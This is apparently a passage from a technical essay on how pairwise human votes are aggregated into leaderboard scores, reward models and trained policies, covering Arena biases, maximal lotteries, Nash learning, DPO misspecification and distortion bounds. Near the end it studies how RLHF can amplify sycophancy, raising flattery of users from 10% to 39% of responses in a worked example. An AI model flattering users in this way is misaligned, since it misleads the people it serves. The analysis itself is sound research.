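If Arena weights votes as described, sampling a model more often narrows its confidence interval without raising its expected score. It also gives the developer more user prompts, and training on those may help. In the study, increasing the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0 to 70% raised its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set of Arena prompts, judged by a language model. Reweighting the votes can't remove that advantage, because the model itself has changed.

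Publishing only the best of several versions biases the score upwards, and pair weights can't correct that either. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from it. The likely size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another.

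Retiring models is the most serious problem for the fit. A retired model is never compared with newer ones, so those pairs have a sampling probability of zero. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The study simulated four models on two kinds of task, with most early battles on the first task and most later ones on the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, nearly all its results against B came from the task on which B was stronger. B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models stayed in the comparisons, and A and D ranked lower.

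Equal pair weights wouldn't correct this, because the votes on B and D would still come mostly from the wrong task. An operator would have to weight votes by prompt type as well as by pair, which is possible only if D answered enough prompts of the second type before it was retired.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends going back to the adaptive rule from the 2024 paper. That rule would stop operators from favouring particular companies, but it samples pairs unevenly by design. Its scores match those from equally sampled pairs only when the inverse weights are applied as well.

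### Building the weights into the score

Frauen and colleagues (2026) define a model's score as a fixed function of the true win probabilities, so the sampling affects only how precisely the score can be estimated. For their version of the Bradley–Terry score, they fit each prompt's log-odds by least squares, giving every pair equal weight however often annotators compared it, and average the results over prompts. They also average each pair's log-odds over the two display orders to cancel any advantage from appearing first. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the result equals the usual scores.

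If population P's preferences are those on a single prompt, this projection puts B ahead of A by 0.40 whether annotators compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs or a tenth as often. The method therefore still has a target. Its use of log-odds is a second choice that can change the order. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, and B beats C 97% of the time. Ordinary maximum likelihood with equal pairs puts A first, because A's win total is 1.40 and B's is 1.37. The projection puts B first by 0.43, because the difference between beating C 97% and 80% of the time counts for much more in log-odds than in wins.

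Estimation starts with a machine-learning model, possibly helped by a language-model judge, that predicts the win probabilities for each prompt. A correction based on the actual votes then removes the bias that errors in those predictions would cause. With this correction, confidence intervals can be valid even when the model is a flexible neural network. Every pair still needs a positive chance of being selected on every kind of prompt, so retired models remain a problem.

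The same framework can estimate other scores, including Borda scores and rank centrality. Rank centrality scores each model by the share of time a person would spend on it if they repeatedly switched from one model to another that they prefer. The ranking also depends on how this process is defined. In the version that Frauen and colleagues write down, the person must switch at every step, and population P's shares are 40% for A, 35% for B and 26% for C. In the usual version the person can stay put, which gives B 43%, A 41% and C 16%. If there were only two models, the first version would make them tie whatever the votes.

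### Keeping the pairwise table

A more radical option is to keep the win probabilities instead of reducing them to a single score. A leaderboard can publish them as a table. For population P, the table would show that most people prefer A to B and that B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. But a table for 50 models has 1,225 entries, and a language model still has to give some answer.

A maximal lottery turns the table into a probability for each candidate. The majority margin of x over y is p(x,y) − p(y,x). A lottery π is maximal if it has no negative expected margin against any candidate:

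Σ π(x) (p(x,y) − p(y,x)) ≥ 0 for every y.

Such a lottery always exists, and linear programming finds it quickly. It is the optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a candidate and the payoff is the margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In a majority cycle of three candidates, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

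| Preferences | A over B | B over C | C over A | Lottery for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| P with C slightly stronger against A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 73%, 9%, 18% |
| Population Q | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The lottery's definition doesn't use pair frequencies. Once every pair has enough votes to estimate its win probability accurately, more votes on A and B don't change the result, and the lottery for population P chooses A under every query distribution that covers all three pairs.

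One weakness of lotteries is that they don't rank the losers. In population P, B and C both get zero, although 90% of annotators prefer B to C. Another is that the result can jump when the winner of a close contest changes. As C's win probability against A passes 50%, A's share drops at once from 100% to 80%. With only 100 votes on A and C in population P, C would appear to win that contest about 13% of the time.

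Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model, instead of a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that do as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy, usually by competing against its own outputs. Halpern and colleagues explain that the solution is exactly a maximal lottery when the set of responses is finite and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They also report a welfare guarantee for the method.

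In practice, the preference model can still depend on how often each pair was queried. A network that can't represent every win probability will be most accurate on the most frequent pairs in its training data, and its errors on the other pairs carry over into the policy.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B this way on three voters with cyclic preferences over red, green and blue. The model named each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF converged on green. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that training finds maximal lotteries in general. They gave the algorithm exact vote shares instead of a learned preference model, drew 10% of each batch uniformly from the colours, and added a bonus for varied answers. The last two choices would push the result towards uniform anyway. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one in the second row of the table,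 would be a harder test.

### Do lotteries satisfy independence?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also argue that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their experiment, they added green to a choice between red and blue, and the trained model still answered blue. But blue was the Condorcet winner both with and without green, so the maximal lottery could not have changed.

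Population Q shows that lotteries are not stable when a candidate is removed. With all three candidates, the lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. Without C, A beats B with probability 2/3, so the lottery always picks A. B's probability falls from 1/3 to zero although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

The probabilities of A and B also fail a condition like Arrow's, which keeps the candidates fixed. If everyone in Q moves C to the bottom of their ranking and leaves A and B in the same order, A becomes the Condorcet winner and again gets all the probability, so B's share changes even though only opinions about C have changed.

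The theorem by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite treats the collective preference as a comparison between lotteries. Its independence condition requires the collective comparison between two lotteries over A and B to depend only on how individuals compare lotteries over A and B. Expected margins meet this condition. In population Q, a sure A beats a sure B by a margin of 1/3 whether or not C is present. Adding C does change the best lottery overall, because a sure A loses to a sure C. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the collective comparison isn't a ranking. In Q, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

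The lottery still has a weaker kind of stability. Removing a candidate with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal, because the margins between the remaining candidates don't change. This applies to green in the experiment and to C in population P. A Borda count doesn't guarantee this kind of stability.

Exact copies are harmless too, since they only divide the original's probability. Near-copies can still greatly change the probability of an individual response, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If someone adds a near-copy of A to population P that beats A 50.1% of the time and does as well as A against B and C, the copy becomes the Condorcet winner and A's probability drops from 100% to zero. Users would barely notice, because the two answers are almost the same.

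### Recording who the annotators are

All these methods start from pooled votes. If the misfit comes from disagreement between groups, a developer can record which annotator cast each vote and fit separate scores for each group. In the two-group mixture, separate fits would recover each group's scores exactly. In population Q, each group has a consistent ranking with a different favourite. Members of a group always agree, so its scores need a penalty to stay finite.

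Pooled votes don't determine which groups produced them. Population P's win probabilities would be exactly the same if 50% of annotators ranked the candidates A, B, C, 40% ranked them B, C, A, 5% ranked them A, C, B and 5% ranked them C, A, B. In that population, 55% of people put A first, instead of 50%. If each person votes only once, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to identify the mix of types, under mild assumptions about how preferences relate to features of the responses.

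Developers who fit several scores usually divide annotators by demographics or by similar voting patterns. Halpern and colleagues describe another method, which fits a small set of reward models, without grouping annotators, so that the models' combined choices match the observed win probabilities. A third method gives each user a short list of numbers, estimated from a few votes, that adjusts a shared model to their taste.

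Fitting separate scores for each group takes more data. If a tenth of 3,000 votes come from one group, its scores rest on only 300 votes. Separate scores also don't settle how the system should respond. It can offer several answers, choose the one that suits the user, or draw one of the fitted models at random for each reply. Halpern and colleagues caution that tailoring answers to users may reinforce their existing views. If everyone must get the same answer, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

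## Training reward models and policies on the comparisons

A reward model's network computes every score from the same parameters, which limits the sets of scores it can produce. The fit is still the weighted projection described earlier, but onto this smaller set. The fitted scores can therefore give the wrong win probabilities, and depend on the pair weights, even when annotators' choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

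A reward model might have only one input, the number of sources an answer cites, which it multiplies by one trained parameter, θ. If answer A cites two sources, B one and C none, the model can put them in only two of the six possible orders: A, B, C and C, B, A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a similar example to show that a linear reward has this limit for any three candidates that lie on a line.

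Suppose the annotators' true scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, the fitted θ is about −1 and C ranks first, although it is the worst answer. If nearly all are between B and C, θ is about 2 and A ranks first. B, the best answer, can't rank first under any weights. The cycle test would not detect this problem, because every cycle sum is zero.

### Separating disagreement from shared parameters

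A larger network or better features can remove this kind of misfit, but no network can fit preferences that no scores fit. The two kinds add up exactly. Let p be the true win probability on a pair, q* the probability from the best free scores and q the one from the network. Then

Σ w D(p‖q) = Σ w D(p‖q*) + Σ w D(q*‖q).

The first term on the right is the misfit that remains with free scores, and the second is what the shared parameters add. Subtracting the right side from the left leaves the sum of w × (p − q*) × (score gap under free scores − score gap under the network). The win-balance equation makes each candidate's weighted errors p − q* cancel, so this sum is zero and the equation holds.

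If annotators from population P compare all pairs equally often, fitting the source-counting model gives θ = 0.42 and a divergence of 0.090 per vote. No scores could remove 0.058 of this, and the other 0.032 comes from having only one parameter. The model ranks A first only because A cites the most sources, whereas free scores rank B first.

Pair weights therefore affect both which free scores come closest to the votes and which of the network's scores come closest to those free scores. A developer can measure both gaps on a small set of responses by collecting many votes on every pair, fitting free scores, and comparing them with the votes and with the reward model's scores. The main training set rarely allows this, because most responses appear in only one comparison.

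### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each response has its own free score and all pairs have equal weight, the fitted scores preserve any preference that all annotators share, provided that each annotator has a consistent ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear reward model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of features from a fixed embedding, can reverse such a preference. This can happen even if every annotator ranks all the candidates, every pair counts equally and each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

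Hollender and Kraiczy explain the cause using an example with a single annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. In a version with round numbers, the two features are detail and accuracy, and the annotator cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
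| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the fit ranks B above C. The squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other. A differs from both other answers by about one unit of detail, so putting weight on detail greatly reduces the loss on those two comparisons. B and C are so similar that ordering them correctly would reduce the loss very little. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.998 and accuracy only 0.055.

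Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect as an explicit limit. Large score gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss, because some annotators always vote the other way. Suppose A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1), C has (0, 0), and C′, a near-copy of C, has (−0.01, 0.01). Two thirds of annotators rank them A, B, C′, C, and one third rank them C′, C, B, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, which give C′ a score 0.001 below C's.

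A reversal of 0.001 between near-copies is harmless in itself. If C′ were ten times as far from C, the fit would rank the two correctly. But a linear reward model applies the same weights to responses outside the data. A new response with features (−1, 1) would score 0.12 below C, although both groups would prefer it under their own feature weights. The error on new responses can therefore be larger than the error in the training data.

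Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof contains an incorrect parameter vector, but that the theorem holds with the correct one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that majority-vote labels restore a consistent majority order whenever linear scores can produce one. But a linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can still violate unanimity.

More flexible models have the same weakness in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some dataset leads the fit to reverse a unanimous preference. Their construction needs 4 candidates for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on the parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers. In each case they choose the dataset after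 fixing the size of the model, and a larger model might fit that dataset. The theorems therefore don't show how often large reward models fail. Halpern and colleagues also point out that developers often train the embedding along with the output layer.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the embedding space. Uniform directions alone are not enough, and the fit can still contradict a consistent majority order. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference, but may need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to even out the directions. A principal component analysis of the rescaled differences would show which directions are rare.

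Another option is to change the rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes filling the ranking from the top. For each position, the rule considers the candidates that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This satisfies both conditions, but assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a separate correction to each candidate's linear score and keeping the corrections small. New responses have no correction, so a second version also penalises the comparisons that the linear part alone gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part of this version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

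### Direct preference optimization

After fitting a reward model, RLHF trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Training raises the policy's average reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. If the policy could take any distribution, the best one would be

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

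Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this expression as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the votes without a separate reward model.

The policy's parameters then limit which scores the fit can produce. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO projects the true rewards onto those the policy can express, with weights set by the number of comparisons on each pair. If the policy can't express the true rewards, its final behaviour depends on how many times each pair was compared.

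Their example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which we can call best, second and worst. Annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, and the policy has a single parameter, θ:

second : best : worst = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1.

Raising θ favours the second-best response at the expense of the best one. The implicit rewards are βθ for the second-best response, −βθ for the best and 0 for the worst, so no value of θ gives the true gaps of 1 between neighbouring responses.

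At the start θ is zero and every fitted win probability is 0.5. Each comparison of second with worst raises θ in proportion to 0.731 − 0.5, because second wins 73.1% of the time. On the same scale, a comparison of best with worst lowers θ by 0.881 − 0.5, and a comparison of best with second lowers it by 2 × (0.731 − 0.5). The factor of 2 arises because θ moves the scores of best and second in opposite directions. Training therefore increases θ, which is the wrong direction, when the number of second–worst comparisons exceeds 2 times the number of best–second comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of best–worst comparisons.

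The table gives the trained policy for β = 1. The reference policy has an average reward of 2.

| Best–second : best–worst : second–worst | Best | Second | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 1 : 1 : 3.65 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 1.90 |
| Almost only second–worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |

In the last two rows, the policy favours the second-best response and serves users worse than it did before training. The calculation assumes unlimited votes and finds the exact minimum, and the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability, so the cause can't be too few votes, a poor optimiser or poor coverage. With the same one-parameter policy, two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would reach an average reward of 2.42 by giving the best response a probability of 66%. DPO falls short of that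 average even with equal counts.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers are not part of the final policy. Without a constraint, they could fit all the votes without any change in the policy, so a penalty confines them to adjustments that would leave the result of RLHF unchanged, at least for small movements from the reference policy.

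In the example, such adjustments can raise or lower best and second together, or move worst by any amount. They account for everything except the gap between best and second, so the implicit rewards are 0.5 for best and −0.5 for second, whatever the counts. At β = 1 the average reward would be 2.20. This is still below 2.42 because the method's approximation is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

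In tests on three small language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how often a model scored a chosen response above a rejected one. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32% relative to the base model, while DPO raised it by 14%. With Qwen3 0.6B, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18% and DPO lowered it by 8%. On the exam-style questions of MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These results suggest that AuxDPO is useful, but accuracy gains alone don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the dependence on pair counts.

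### How much value a policy can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how well the trained policy serves users on average when they disagree. Each user assigns every response x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). κ is the Bradley–Terry temperature, and a larger κ makes choices more decisive. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average value that the method's policy reaches, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a permitted policy could have given users twice the average value.

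Some distortion is unavoidable because the sigmoid flattens, so votes understate strong preferences. Near zero, the win probability rises by κ/4 per unit of value, but over the full range from 0 to 1 it rises by only σ(κ) − 1/2. The ratio of the two is

K = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and K is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below K when each user votes once. In their proof, a small minority values one response at 1 and everyone else places a small value on each of the others, in proportions that make every pair a tie. The minority's favourite has K times the average value of any other response, but no method can identify it from the votes.

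| Setting | Reward model | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference policy, responses sampled independently | At most K², and at least about κ for large κ | K |
| Limited distance, responses sampled independently | Can grow exponentially in κ | K |
| Limited distance, pairs sampled in a correlated way | No upper limit | K |

Nash learning, which trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences, does better because its policy gets at least half the votes against every permitted policy, including the most valuable one. Two policies that tie in votes can differ in value by at most a factor of K. A reward model compares two responses indirectly, through their results against other responses, so the factor K can apply twice.

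In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, DPO has the same distortion as a reward model because they assume that the policy can take any distribution. The losses in the example from Gopalan and colleagues arise from dropping that assumption and would add to this distortion.

The exponential loss arises in the three-candidate population described earlier, where κ is 5, most users value c far above a, and 3% value only b. When c appears about 148 times as often as a or b, b's fitted score is about 0.03 higher than a's, although a's average value is more than six times b's.

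This would not matter if the policy could choose c, which has the highest score and the highest average value. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never produces c. With a divergence limit of log 2, the policy can move all its probability to a or to b, but can't make c common. It therefore chooses b, and users get an average value of 0.03 instead of 0.19.

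The loss grows quickly with κ. At κ = 10, b can rank above a with a minority of only 0.02% if a is worth 0.1 to everyone else and c appears about 22,000 times as often as a or b. The average value of a is then about 500 times that of b.

The construction is extreme in two ways. The fitted score of b is only slightly higher than that of a, so only a policy that acts on very small differences in score would choose b so heavily. The reference policy must also make c so improbable that c's much higher score can't make up for it. The example shows that no general guarantee exists, but not how much value a typical deployment loses.

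With correlated sampling, where the choice of one response affects which response it meets, the loss is unbounded at any temperature. Nash learning keeps its bound in all these cases because it uses each pair's win rate, however rare the pair is, though it still needs enough votes on each pair. In the example with κ = 5, a meets b in about 0.3% of comparisons, or 340 out of 100,000. That is plenty to see that 71% of users prefer a to b, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives those votes very little weight.

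### When the pairs come from the reference policy

The loss in this example depends on annotators mostly seeing a response that the policy will hardly ever produce. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which both responses come from the fine-tuned model that RLHF starts from. If the pairs in the example came from the reference policy, nearly all votes would be between a and b. The fit would put a ahead by about 0.9, and the policy would choose a.

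Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion in this case can reach about κ for large κ, but they have no upper limit for a policy that must stay near the reference. The K² limit applies only when the policy can move anywhere.

More is known about the direction in which the policy moves. If the policy can take any distribution, the response with the highest Borda score against the reference policy gets the largest proportional increase in probability, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much any behaviour changes. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for others. Then

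change in the behaviour's share = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the reference policy.

A few high-scoring responses can dominate the result because of the exponential. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user. Nine tenths of these score 1 point below ordinary responses and one tenth score 4 points above them, so flattery scores 0.5 points lower on average. At β = 4, training reduces flattery from 10% to 9.8% of responses. At β = 1, it raises flattery to 39%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect a decrease in both cases.

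### Keeping the comparisons matched to the policy

To know how a fit weighted the pairs, a developer has to record how each pair was produced. The useful details are the model version and sampling settings behind each response, the rule that paired them, any later filtering and the number of annotators. Without these details, the developer can count past comparisons but can't tell which pairs the procedure made rare or excluded.

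Before training the policy, the developer can estimate which responses it will favor by sampling from the reference policy and weighting each response by e^(r/β). If a handful of responses carry most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable, and so are the reward model's scores for those responses unless annotators have compared similar ones. The developer should check how often annotators compared the likely responses with each other, because the total number of votes on them can be misleading. In the example from Gölz and colleagues, a and b each took part in about half of all comparisons, but almost always against c.

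It also helps to set aside pairs on which several annotators all agreed, and count how many the reward model reverses. With DPO, the same test applies to the implicit rewards. The developer should also check whether the preferred responses are more probable under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and have annotators compare the two policies' answers. These two checks would reveal the problems in the example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the best response became less probable and the average reward fell.

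Each round of training makes earlier checks out of date, because the new policy produces different responses. The developer can collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses and fit them separately before merging them with the old ones. If the two fits order the same kinds of response differently, merging the datasets would favour the one with more votes, which is usually the older one. If annotators' opinions haven't changed, the fit to the new comparisons is the better guide for the next round, because its pair weights match the responses the policy now produces.
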